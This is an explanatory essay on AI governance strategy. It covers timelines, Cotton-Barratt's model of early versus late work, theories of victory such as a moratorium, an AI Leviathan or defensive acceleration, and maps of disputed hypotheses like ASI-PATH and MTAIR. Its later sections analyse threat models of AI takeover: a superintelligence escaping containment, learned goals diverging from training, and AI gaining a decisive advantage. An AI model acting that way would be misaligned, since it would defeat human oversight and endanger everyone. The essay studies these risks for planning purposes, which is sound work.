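Suppose Pace puts the chance of a solution at 20% and the chance that a solution would be implemented well at 90%, while Ngo puts them at 80% and 50%. (Only Ngo's 50% is a real estimate.) A research programme that raises the chance of a solution by 10 percentage points adds 9 points to the chance of success on Pace's figures and 5 on Ngo's. A policy programme that raises the chance of good implementation by 10 points adds 2 on Pace's figures and 8 on Ngo's. Pace therefore has good reason to choose research and Ngo to choose policy, and each would switch if he accepted the other's figures.

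Pace's premise that alignment is hard accounts only for the low first factor. The high second factor does at least as much to justify his preference, but the post never states it. If Pace thought good implementation had only a 15% chance, the research programme would add 1.5 points and the policy programme would still add 2.

### What Pace changed in 2020

Pace had become less sceptical of policy by the time he wrote *My Updating Thoughts on AI policy* (2020). A paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made him excited about policy research for the first time. An interview with Tom Kalil, a former White House official, had persuaded him that people inside government can get a lot done in four to eight years.

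The interview also made Pace less keen on approaching governments in the near term. He learned from Kalil that a president can carry out a concrete plan but can't do much with a request to care more about AI safety, and he thought almost nobody knew what plan to offer. He considered a ban on lethal autonomous weapons an example of proposing a concrete policy too early, because keeping a human in the loop achieves little if that person doesn't understand the system.

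He also changed his mind about who should look for problems. Machine learning researchers have strong incentives not to conclude that their own field does harm, so he suggested leaving that judgement to others, such as economists or regulators. After thinking for an hour or two about what governments could usefully do, he listed new research centres on AI and economics, standards for releasing machine learning work and, if those went well, talks with other countries.

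The essay about the missing fire alarm was still central to how Pace thought about timing. He now thought governments could do more than he had previously estimated, but he was no more confident that anyone knew what to ask them for. Muehlhauser reported much the same difficulty later that year.

### Early and late AGI

Pace took his preference for early scenarios from *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for AGI that arrives within 20 years with work for AGI that arrives in the 50 years after that. He noted that almost everyone at the time thought the later period much more likely, but argued that extra work aimed at the earlier one might still be worth more.

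The argument assumes we don't know how much work the problem needs. If it is equally likely to need 1 to 10 units, 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000, then raising the total from 10 units to 100 improves the chance of success as much as raising it from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. The chance of success therefore grows with the logarithm of total work, and one more unit raises it by an amount inversely proportional to the total.

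If AGI comes early, people will have had less time to work on the problem, so one more unit makes a bigger difference. Suppose they will do 10 units of work in total if AGI comes soon, which has a probability of 0.2, and 100 units if it comes late, which has a probability of 0.8. Leaving out a constant that is the same for both, the values of one more unit are:

$$\text{early: }\frac{0.2}{10}=0.02\qquad\qquad\text{late: }\frac{0.8}{100}=0.008$$

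Work for early AGI is worth 2.5 times as much, although early AGI is only a quarter as likely. Changing any one input far enough reverses the ranking.

| Input | Value in the example | Late work is worth more if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AGI comes early | 20% | below about 9% |
| Total work if AGI comes late | 100 units | below 40 units |
| Units of late work gained by spending one unit now | 1 | above 2.5 |

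The last row covers what Cotton-Barratt called leverage. Someone who spends a year recruiting may gain the field three years of later work. That work is worth 0.024, more than a year of direct work aimed at early AGI. Recruits who need a decade to become useful help little if AGI arrives early.

Cotton-Barratt warned that the result also depends quite a bit on the assumption that success grows with the logarithm of total work. If it grew with the square root instead, an extra unit of work would be worth 0.063 for early AGI and 0.08 for late AGI (again leaving out a shared constant), and the ranking would reverse.

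This creates a tension in Pace's model, as a commenter on his post pointed out, because planning for very short timelines seems pointless if alignment is so hard. If everyone were sure that alignment takes at least 50 units, they would expect an eleventh unit to achieve nothing if AGI comes early and to help only if it comes late. Pace can keep both premises if "hard" means that alignment will probably take a lot of work but might take only a little. The commenter added that even with a good solution, the people building AI need time to notice it and agree to use it.

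Cotton-Barratt's own comparison included one more factor. People can see better what will be useful in the near future, a consideration he called nearsightedness. With $S$ for the early problem and $L$ for the late one, the ratio of their values is

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

where $p$ is the probability of facing the problem, $n$ is how relevant today's work is to it, and $r$ is the total work it will receive. He collected estimates from colleagues at the institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes early work about 3.3 times as valuable.

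He then built a second model that leaned the other way. It assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. An extra unit then matters more for whichever problem has had less work *up to now*. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. This makes the ratio 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late work is worth about 1.5 times as much as early work.

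Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the models. The estimates also varied enormously. Combining the lowest answers in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12, and combining the highest about 150. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that a very good opportunity in one could beat a typical opportunity in the other. He only weakly favoured more work on the early case, partly because people avoid it for fear of looking silly if AGI doesn't arrive. But he also worried that too much of it could discredit the field if the threat didn't materialise on schedule.

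He advised considering a portfolio of separate efforts, and the example shows why. If donors add 15 units to the early problem, its total rises to 25 and the value of the next unit falls to 0.2/25 = 0.008, the same as for the late problem. From then on, they should give one of every five new units to the early problem and the other four to the late one. Pace acknowledged that his quotation slightly misrepresented the report, which was largely undecided. But he said reading it had moved him towards short-term work, which he thought especially neglected.

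### The premises in late 2026

The premise that alignment is hard has not yet been tested on an AGI. The evidence of misbehaving models that Berger and Oehlsen cited fits the premise, but some people in the field now think existing methods are probably good enough and that careless or malicious users are the bigger danger.

People have grown more doubtful that alignment decides most of the outcome. Some now put much of their effort into "better futures", which means improving how well things go if humanity keeps control. They think two worlds that both solve alignment can still differ greatly in value, depending on who holds power and how they use it.

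Timing remains uncertain, as Yudkowsky expected. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) describes a continuing debate between people who expect transformative AI soon and people who expect it much later. He quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, but people can't test the premise as literally stated until AGI arrives and they can look back at the two years before it.

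The essay's practical lesson has held up less well. It encouraged people to expect that no event would make worrying about AI respectable, but ChatGPT and its successors alarmed many people, including some in government, while experts still disagreed about timelines. One former sceptic of policy work now says that the essay's basic idea turned out to be false. In the debate with Pace, Ngo had predicted that AI less capable than people would cause political shocks and make governments turn to advisers, although he expected this to take a few decades. Anyone who accepted the essay's lesson in 2018 had a reason to undervalue policy work.

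The preference for early scenarios is still disputed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, separates the probability of each timeline from the difference people can make if it comes true. In the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, they argue that the usual case for focusing on short timelines misses major considerations on the other side. One reply to *Broad Timelines* defends the preference on the different ground that work aimed at short timelines is usually still useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well.

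*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, June 2026) argues that discussions of timelines should ask what people can do to shape the outcome, not what AI can do. To quantify the difference people can make, tlevin starts from another researcher's forecast of when the important decisions will fall. Relative to work for decisions in 2029–2036, tlevin counts work for earlier decisions three times as heavily and work for later ones a third as heavily. This puts about 44% of the total weight before 2029. The multipliers come from a rough reuse of answers to a slightly different survey question, and tlevin concedes that they could be totally wrong.

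Under Cotton-Barratt's formula, a better estimate would need both the probability of early AGI and the total resources going to each case. If the probability of early AGI in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.5, early work becomes ten times as valuable as late work. But if donors respond by raising the total for the early case from 10 units to 100, early and late work become equally valuable. Whether short-timeline work is still neglected is therefore a decision crux, and Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline. Delaney also thinks that people with the same forecast should specialise differently, with staff at leading AI developers and officials in key government posts focusing more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones.

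## Theories of victory and the assumptions they rest on

Pace's premises describe how hard the problem is and how soon it might arrive, but not what the world would look like after people solve it. Other planners start with a picture of success and ask what would have to be true to reach it. They call the result a theory of victory, a term from military strategy for the conditions that count as winning and a broad plan for achieving them.

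In *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), Katzke and Bullock of the AI research organisation Convergence Analysis argue that people in AI governance have mostly described outcomes to avoid, such as losing control of an AI or letting someone misuse one. A strategy for preventing one of these outcomes can accidentally undermine efforts to prevent another. They draw an analogy to chess, where beginners often do better to learn one sound arrangement of pieces than to study every opening trap.

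### What counts as victory

The proposed goal is "existential security", which means that AI poses a negligible existential risk permanently, or at least until people have had time to choose their future carefully. An "endgame" is any state that 	provides this security. A commenter proposed the term in response to Carlsmith's waystations. A theory of victory combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it.

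Katzke and Bullock argue that existential risk can't just be managed continually, as most risks are, because any risk that isn't negligible will almost certainly lead to catastrophe eventually. If the probability of catastrophe is $r$ every year, the chance of avoiding one for $n$ years is $(1-r)^n$. At 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of getting through a century and almost no chance of getting through a thousand years.

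This conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the total probability of catastrophe is only about 14%, however long humanity lasts. A world that keeps getting safer could do well without ever reaching a recognisable moment of victory.

Their threshold is also looser than "negligible" suggests. They ask for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. At a constant annual risk, an expected time of 500 years means a 0.2% chance of failure each year, or about 18% over a century.

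Convergence Analysis has further tests for a good theory of victory. The endgame should keep humanity's options open, which rules out a perfectly secure dictatorship. The strategy should be plausible, which rules out relying on every major AI company to stop voluntarily and at once. It should also tell people what to do, which rules out hoping that AI development runs into an unforeseen technical barrier.

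The theory should also work across all plausible combinations of facts about AI. In practice, that probably means a set of conditional plans, such as one strategy if transformative AI is five years away and another if it is thirty. Nuclear deterrence would fail as an endgame, even though nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because it works only while the nuclear powers behave rationally.

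### Three routes to an endgame

One route is a moratorium, in which an international agreement indefinitely prevents AI development beyond some threshold. This would be secure as long as it held, and humanity could lift it later. It would require unprecedented coordination and tight control over computing power, while each country would worry about a rival gaining a decisive advantage.

How long a moratorium has to last affects what its supporters must ask for. One reader pointed out that better algorithms could eventually let a laptop run a dangerous model, so a permanent ban might have to cover personal computers. But they thought controlling data centres would probably be enough for 10 or 20 years.

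The second route is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer could impose it, or several developers could set it up together. This route requires knowing how to control such a system, and mistakes in its design could be permanent.

Convergence Analysis suggests that a Leviathan isn't worth it if the first transformative AI is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. This rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first transformative AI has a 40% chance of pursuing bad goals, and a moratorium without a Leviathan has a 30% chance of succeeding. By this rule, the Leviathan isn't worth it. But if a failed moratorium always ends in catastrophe, the moratorium has only a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the Leviathan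 has a 60% chance.

If a failed moratorium instead leads to someone building transformative AI with the same 40% chance of bad goals, attempting a moratorium ends in catastrophe 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of the time and is the better route. What happens after a moratorium fails is therefore a decision crux between the two routes.

The third route is "defensive acceleration", a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum. Governments would promote technologies that favour defenders, such as better cybersecurity and biosecurity, and discourage those that favour attackers, until defence has a lasting lead over offence. It's often hard to tell in advance whether a technology will favour defenders or attackers, and companies seeking profit have little reason to make the distinction. If the plan also needs countries to agree to slow down offensive AI, it faces the same obstacles as a moratorium. Katzke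 and Bullock think it might work better alongside another theory than alone.

The first two routes have precedents from the 1940s. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to coordinate before an arms race began. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to insist on disarmament almost everywhere else, if necessary through one or two brief wars. Albert Einstein thought such a war would be neither brief nor easy, and would leave the West policing the Soviet Union for generations.

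AI differs from the bomb in ways that affect both plans. Thieves can copy a trained model, so a monopoly on AI may be shorter than the American monopoly on the bomb, which lasted four years. A country that builds transformative AI first might also lose control of it. If loss of control is likely enough, being first isn't worth it, which should make a moratorium easier to negotiate.

### Strategic parameters

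Whether a theory of victory can work depends heavily on facts outside the planner's control. In LawAI's literature review *Advanced AI governance*, Matthijs Maas calls these facts strategic parameters, which he defines as features of the world that significantly determine the strategic nature of the governance challenge. Technical parameters include how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard alignment is. Deployment parameters concern who will build advanced AI and how they will use it, and governance parameters concern when and why attempts to shape AI are likely to work.

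Maas treats disagreements about these parameters as the cruxes between approaches because the parameters determine which interventions are necessary, workable or beneficial. For example, two people who want the same future can disagree about a treaty because only one of them thinks China would comply.

In an earlier project, *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas (2022) sorted approaches into 15 "strategic perspectives", the last of which is a placeholder for any he hadn't thought of. A perspective combines assumptions about the parameters with a theory of victory, historical analogies, intermediate goals and near-term actions. The table contrasts two perspectives. The aims are Maas's, and the other rows are a reconstruction based on similar plans by other writers.

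| | Partisan | Containing |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Pick a champion and help it develop transformative AI first, safely or in the service of good values | Coordinate so that transformative AI comes late or never |
| Technical assumption | The champion can align its AI before rivals catch up | Alignment is too hard to solve in the time available |
| Governance assumption | Rivals won't cooperate, and the champion will use its power well | Rivals will accept limits and can check on one another |
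| Theory of victory | The champion's AI protects the world from dangerous AI | Nobody builds dangerous AI |
| Historical analogy | The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 | Restraint over biological weapons and human cloning |
| Intermediate goal | A longer lead over rivals | International control of large training runs |
| Near-term action | Invest in domestic chips and a national AI project | Develop ways to verify how countries use their chips |

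One organisation could hardly pursue both, because a bigger lead for the champion gives its rivals a reason to race and to distrust any treaty it proposes. Each perspective also rests on several assumptions. Someone who learned that alignment was easy would lose much of the case for Containing, but wouldn't have to become a Partisan, because the champion might still abuse its power. When Maas mapped the perspectives by their optimism about technology and governance, a reader similarly pointed out that you can infer a lot about a person's optimism from their perspective, but that equally optimistic people can hold different perspectives.

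Maas said his own choice of perspective would depend on timelines and the chances of alignment. By default he preferred a portfolio that included research, alignment tools for existing systems, flexible institutions and building a community of advisers. If timelines were extremely short and the chances of alignment reasonably good, he would switch to two other perspectives: establishing policies today that are explicitly tailored to future AI, and preparing to align the first AGI and then use it to reduce the risk from unsafe systems. If alignment were extremely unlikely to succeed, he would switch to Containing. He held this view only weakly. He also agreed with a reader's suggestion that each perspective should come with a list of the kinds of news that would change his mind.

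### Which strategy suits which world

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* examines the parameters more systematically and compares three strategies that roughly match the endgames above. "Cooperative Development" uses national and international rules to give trustworthy developers an advantage, so that many aligned systems can defend against dangerous ones. In "Strategic Advantage", the United States or a group of allies takes over AI companies, formally or in effect, and races to a dominant position. A "Global Moratorium" restricts training large models until alignment and governance catch up.

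The table lists the conditions that favour each strategy. The conditions for Strategic Advantage include Parikh's point, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, about what a dominant power would need.

| Strategy | Alignment difficulty | Time until transformative AI | What else it needs | Can planners switch later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | Easy, or harder if there is enough time | Long | Companies make a good-faith effort to follow the rules | Yes, to either of the others |
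| Strategic Advantage | Easy to moderate | Short, under about 5 years | A large lead, AI that is easy to control, or a takeoff fast enough to turn a small lead into a big one | Only with great difficulty, because racing destroys trust |
| Global Moratorium | Very hard, or easier if time is extremely short | Short to moderate | Major powers accept limits and can verify them | Probably to Cooperative Development, but not to Strategic Advantage |

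"Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from limited economic importance to automating the whole economy, or from below human ability to far above it. The balance between offence and defence also matters. Strategic Advantage looks better if attackers benefit more from AI than defenders do, because there is then more to gain from keeping the technology in few hands. According to the analysis, short timelines tend to favour attackers, because one attacker can use a new tool at once, while a whole society has to adopt the defence.

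Even if Cooperative Development isn't the best strategy today, the last column shows that it's easier to change course from it than from a race. If planners learn that alignment is very hard, they can tighten the existing rules into a moratorium, which would be much harder to do after starting a race. A moratorium can also be hard to leave safely. If chips keep improving while research on frontier AI stops, lifting the ban could cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

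These recommendations rest on large assumptions. The analysis treats all three strategies as feasible in principle, although it ranks Cooperative Development as the easiest to enact and a moratorium as the hardest. It also assumes the reader starts out roughly indifferent between them. Its example of an extremely short timeline was transformative AI in 2027, which is now months away.

A planner who isn't sure about the parameters can't just pick the most likely row. One critic argued that Cooperative Development is best only if alignment is extremely likely to be easy, because misalignment would be so much worse than a moratorium. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Cooperative Development leads to catastrophe 5% of the time if alignment is easy and 80% if it is very hard, while a moratorium leads to catastrophe 10% of the time if alignment is easy and 30% if it is very hard. If alignment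 is 80% likely to be easy and otherwise very hard, the overall risk is 20% with Cooperative Development and 14% with a moratorium. Cooperative Development has the lower risk only if the chance of very hard alignment is below about 9%.

The critic allowed an exception if a moratorium might permanently prevent good AI. If this possibility adds 10 percentage points to the moratorium's risk in both cases, the threshold rises to about 27% and Cooperative Development is ahead again. Someone's choice between these strategies can therefore depend on how likely they think a moratorium is to be permanent, even if their view of alignment stays the same.

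### The Strategic Visions report

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance* (Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) sets out nine visions of how the world might get through the arrival of powerful AI. The report addresses three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. The visions differ in how far governments are involved, how centralised AI development is and how countries relate to one another. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a course unit that uses the report, places them on two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development. The Strategic Advantage vision would fall in the centralised, government-run corner.

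They subjectively rated each vision's feasibility and each of its three risks. Keeping the risks separate makes some trade-offs easier to see. A single national project might make it easier to prevent an AI takeover by removing competition within the country, but it would also give a few people enormous power and might provoke a rival into war. Two officials who agreed on every rating could still choose different visions if one feared dictatorship more than the other.

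The report then works from cruxes to visions to policy. The cruxes include the pace of AI progress and how much AI will transform relations between countries. If a lead in AI soon brings military dominance, a country that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before it's too late. If AI changes the balance of power slowly, a lead is more like an ordinary economic advantage.

Delaney and colleagues' example of a policy that depends on such beliefs is increasing the American lead over China, which looks less valuable in visions where the goal is to preserve an international balance of power. Their example of a robust objective, one that almost every vision supports, is better cybersecurity at AI developers, though the reasons for supporting it can differ. A supporter of American dominance wants to keep models away from rivals, while a supporter of a moratorium doesn't want stolen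 models running where no inspector can find them.

Better security might still cause problems for some visions. In one proposal, countries deter any rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Defences against theft could also make sabotage harder, which would weaken the threat.

### Finding cruxes and robust actions

A planner can find a decision crux by comparing two visions, looking for a parameter on which they differ, and asking whether a different value would change what to do now. Strategic Advantage and a Global Moratorium both suit short timelines, but Strategic Advantage needs alignment to be manageable, while a Global Moratorium makes most sense if alignment is very hard. The table below compares three possible grants, assuming short timelines. The numbers are invented and give the percentage points by which each grant lowers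 the probability of catastrophe.

| Grant | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a national AI project | 4 | −3 |
| Prepare a treaty on large training runs | 0 | 3 |
| Help developers protect models from theft | 2 | 2 |

Alignment difficulty is a decision crux because the best grant is the national project if alignment is moderately hard and the treaty if it is very hard. Protection against theft is robust because it helps equally in both cases, although it is never the best grant once the funder knows how hard alignment is. It has the highest expected value if the probability that alignment is very hard is between about 29% and 67%. Below that range the funder should back the national project, and above it the treaty.

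The crux still matters when there is a robust option. At a probability of 50%, protection against theft removes 2 points, but a funder who first learned how hard alignment is would remove 3.5 on average. That knowledge would therefore be worth 1.5 points, almost as much as the grant itself. A sensible funder might pay for security now and also for research on the crux.

The probabilities in this calculation apply to the parameter rather than the visions. When a reader of Maas's project suggested giving each perspective a probability and dividing resources accordingly, another asked what the probabilities would be *of*. We can assign a probability to a claim like "alignment is very hard", but not to a recommendation like "pick a champion", which can't be true or false.

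### Does success need a plan?

The same sceptic identified with ten of Maas's perspectives and thought people should do more or less everything on the list, taking opportunities as they arose and adapting as the facts changed. On this view, asking for a full path to victory is a mistake, because success may come from many useful actions that nobody fitted into a single plan. For example, the programme to dismantle Soviet warheads made the world safer without any theory of how to end nuclear risk.

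People are also bad at forecasting the conditions that a plan would depend on. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that for over a decade, forecasts repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off or decline, while it continued at about 25% a year. They expect AI to be even harder to regulate than earlier technologies. BlueDot describes their alternative as a strategy for acting when you don't know which world you're in. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, similarly favours measures that governments are unlikely to regret. He argues that many safeguards against catastrophe also make AI products more reliable and reduce harms that people face today.

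Maas largely accepted the sceptic's point. He said that people can combine many of the perspectives, and that a portfolio is probably better than a single choice while the parameters are uncertain. But some actions interfere with others. For example, one approach would have advocates talk openly to policymakers about AGI, while others would avoid the subject, and supporting one champion can undermine a joint international programme. Maas added that as people become more confident about the parameters, the perspectives stop looking like equally good investments.

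Convergence Analysis has a similar answer for people who can't yet choose a theory of victory. They can prefer actions that support several theories, such as raising public awareness of AI risk or strengthening AI governance organisations, and commit to one theory or a compatible group only if they find few such actions. Much of the objection therefore stands, since a funder can do useful work without a complete plan. But the funder still needs to compare plans to tell which actions support several of them and which help one but undermine others.

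A theory of victory that needs little institutional support can be worth working on even if a plan with more support would be safer, because that support may not be available. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much institutional support they would have. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which has the most support, and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has limited computing power for safety work. After considering both the likelihood and the danger of each level of support, he concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D.

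In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed description of what success would look like, also called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) defends the exercise by asking what it would take to tell our children honestly that we rose to the occasion. It suggests that being unable to imagine an answer is itself a problem.

Plan A is specific enough that readers can disagree with particular parts of it, which makes it useful for finding cruxes. One reader preferred a version that lets research on algorithms continue but heavily restricts the supply of computing power, and thought this restriction alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A relies more on stopping progress in algorithms. Whether governments can restrain research on algorithms, or only the supply of chips, is a strategic parameter that would affect whether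 a funder should pay for ways to monitor laboratories or ways to track hardware.

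## Maps of how the disputed hypotheses connect

The strategic parameters behind a theory of victory affect one another. If AI improves very suddenly, developers have less time to fix an unsafe system, and governments have less time to agree on a treaty. A planner who considers alignment and treaties separately can miss that both depend partly on the speed of AI progress. Some researchers have therefore mapped which claims depend on which, so that people can trace a disagreement about plans to the question where it starts.

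### From a brain scan to catastrophe

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to assess, for example, the safety of nuclear power plants. It starts with an accident at the top and branches downwards into the events that could combine to cause it. If an AND gate joins several events, all of them must happen to cause the event above. If an OR gate joins them, any one is enough. For independent events with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the probability of the event above is

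$$P_{\text{AND}}=\prod_i p_i\qquad\qquad P_{\text{OR}}=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

ASI-PATH, the model by Barrett and Baum, is a fault tree with the intervention boxes of an influence diagram attached. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The accident is a catastrophe in which a superintelligence takes control from humanity and then does enormous harm. It begins as a "seed AI", which can design a better version of itself, which designs a better one again. Six conditions must all hold:

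- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the AI becomes powerful enough to dominate the world.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

One way to build a seed AI is to emulate a whole human brain. Someone has to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the images into a digital model of its neurons, and run the model on a computer, so an AND gate joins these three steps. The emulation could then design AI systems, as people do, and speed itself up with more hardware. The next gate up is an OR gate, because a seed AI need not be based on the brain. Either kind leads to catastrophe only if the other five conditions also hold.

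The gates show how much an intervention can achieve. A ban on detailed brain scans would block emulation but leave every other route open. Suppose, using invented numbers, that emulation has a 10% chance of producing a seed AI, the other routes together have a 40% chance, and the remaining five conditions have a 20% chance of all holding. The risk of catastrophe is then 9.2%, and the ban lowers it only to 8%. Halving the chance that containment fails would instead lower the risk to 4.6%, because every route to catastrophe requires containment to fail.

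Takeoff speed affects several interventions. The box for enhancing human abilities has arrows only to slow takeoffs, because even enhanced people couldn't keep up with a fast one. The proposal to shape an AI's goals through reward and punishment while it grows also needs a slow takeoff. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff therefore has reason to expect little from either intervention.

But a fault tree can mislead if one fact affects two branches. Barrett and Baum mention that a seed AI built earlier might take off more slowly and be easier to contain, but people would have had less time to learn how to give it safe goals. Containment and goals are in separate branches, so someone who multiplies the branches' probabilities as if they were independent will miss this connection.

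### When the type of gate is a crux

Barrett and Baum labelled one gate in their tree "AND/OR?" because they didn't know which type to use. That part of the tree lists four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else that might work. One measure might be enough, since an AI that is open to correction might not need safe goals at the start, but all four might be needed, since safe goals are useless if they change later. Barrett and Baum named the combination of measures needed as a key uncertainty.

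Suppose four measures each independently have a 50% chance of failing, and a funder can either improve one a lot or improve all four a little. The table gives the chance that the measures as a whole fail.

| | One working measure is enough | All four must work |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| Cut one measure's chance of failure to 10% | 1.3% | 88.8% |
| Cut every measure's chance of failure to 40% | 2.6% | 87.0% |

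The type of gate is a decision crux because the funder should concentrate on one measure if one is enough, but spread the money if all four must work. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate. With these numbers, concentrating is better if the probability that one measure is enough exceeds about 57%.

Gates are easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if *either* the limits on takeoff *or* the later containment of the superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they say the AI has to take off *and* escape. If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, the first version gives a 75% chance that containment fails and the second gives 25%.

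### Cottier and Shah's map of disagreements

In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram of the hypotheses behind different arguments about alignment. It shows why researchers disagree about a possible catastrophe, whereas a fault tree shows how one could happen. Most of the hypotheses are yes-or-no questions, and arrows lead from each answer to the scenarios, research approaches and further hypotheses it favours. Readers can also "defer" on a question they find too unclear to answer. The table shows four of the hypotheses.

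| Hypothesis | A yes favours | A no favours |
|---|---|---|
| The first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal | Near-certain proof of safety before launch | Correcting mistakes as they appear |
| AI abilities will jump suddenly | Getting alignment right beforehand | Learning by trial and error |
| Present machine learning methods can scale up to AGI | Safety research on present methods | Research on the foundations of intelligence |
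| An AI that tries to help its overseer will tend to correct small errors in its own alignment | Building such an AI and improving it in practice | Near-certain proof of safety before launch |

Cottier and Shah call the first hypothesis a strong crux. If AGI is a single agent with goals that conflict with ours, it may find a way around any safeguard that isn't almost perfect. The main alternative on the map is a large collection of specialised AI services, none of which pursues broad goals over a long period. Supporters of the agent hypothesis argue that agents will be more efficient or easier for people to think about. Opponents point to how engineers usually build things. A separate hypothesis is that an agent might develop by accident, even if nobody sets out to build one.

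Resolving a disputed hypothesis may not settle what to do, as the third one shows. Progress since 2019 is good evidence that machine learning can scale a long way. But a researcher can accept this and still prefer foundational work, because they think aligning an AI takes a much deeper understanding of intelligence than building one does.

The arrows represent soft evidence, and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow them blindly. When a reader asked why one arrow led from agent-like AI to people losing out economically, the reply gave a possible reason, but the original reason was uncertain after a few months because nobody had written it down in detail. According to the same reply, another link was left out because it was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". So a missing arrow here, unlike one in an influence diagram, may only mean that a link was left out to save space.

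A commenter noticed that the map's hypotheses were almost all technical. The map covers AI accidents, but not deliberate misuse or the possibility that AI makes nuclear war more likely. It also leaves out whether AI researchers will be careful by default, which affects the risk of accidents. A funder choosing between alignment research and policy would find only alignment research on the map.

### How MTAIR extended the map

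The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to add more hypotheses and newer research to this map and turn it into software that could calculate probabilities. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and Cottier also worked on it. In August 2021, the team began publishing the map as a series of forum posts. According to the series introduction, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the team also wanted readers' comments as expert input.

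The team planned three kinds of node: disputed hypotheses, agendas for technical research or governance, and catastrophes. They grouped the nodes into modules, each with its own smaller map. Most of the modules concern "high-level machine intelligence", which the team expected to come before transformative AI and probably cause it.

| Part of the map | Modules | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brain science, hardware, progress in AI, the race between developers, analogies with human evolution and other cases | How close are people to building high-level machine intelligence? |
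| Development | Paths to high-level machine intelligence, takeoff, learned optimisation | How will it arrive, how suddenly will it improve, and what will it try to do? |
| Safety | Research agendas | Can developers align it beforehand, or correct it later? |
| Failure | Takeover by misaligned AI, gradual loss of control | How could it end in catastrophe? |

Learned optimisation means that a system trained for one objective can learn to pursue another. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving descendants, but people often pursue pleasure even when this leaves them with fewer. An AI rewarded for being helpful might similarly end up pursuing a different goal.

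On the map, developers have two ways to avoid misaligned AI. They can align it in advance by choosing a good objective and making sure the AI adopts it. Or they can correct its course later, perhaps because they have made it "corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction. If both fail, one AI or a coalition may gain a decisive advantage and cause a catastrophe. The module for gradual loss of control also covers catastrophes in which nobody gains such an advantage. *Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence*, a post in the series, describes these failures as the model's main outputs.

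### What the arrows mean

An arrow on the MTAIR map means that information about one node changes the estimate of another. As on an influence diagram, the first node doesn't have to cause the second. For example, if human intelligence evolved suddenly, a researcher may expect AI to improve suddenly too, even though human evolution has no effect on how fast a future AI improves.

This works well for showing why people hold their beliefs, but it limits how a planner can use the map. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but holding up the needle won't prevent one. To predict what a grant would achieve, a planner needs arrows that represent causes, at least between the grant and the catastrophe. Some arrows on the MTAIR map represent causes, but the planner has to check each one.

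The team gave an example of a chain of disputes:

1. People disagree about whether high-level machine intelligence will act as an agent. An agent is more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor.
2. They also disagree about whether it could succeed at either.
3. If it could, a very fast takeoff is more likely.
4. A very fast takeoff affects the probability of catastrophe, since people would have little time to respond.

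Even without numbers, the chain shows that this route requires both agency and feasible self-improvement. Two people who are both certain that no AI could improve itself or design a better successor don't need to settle whether one would try in order to agree about this route. They might still need to discuss agency, because an agent could be dangerous without a fast takeoff.

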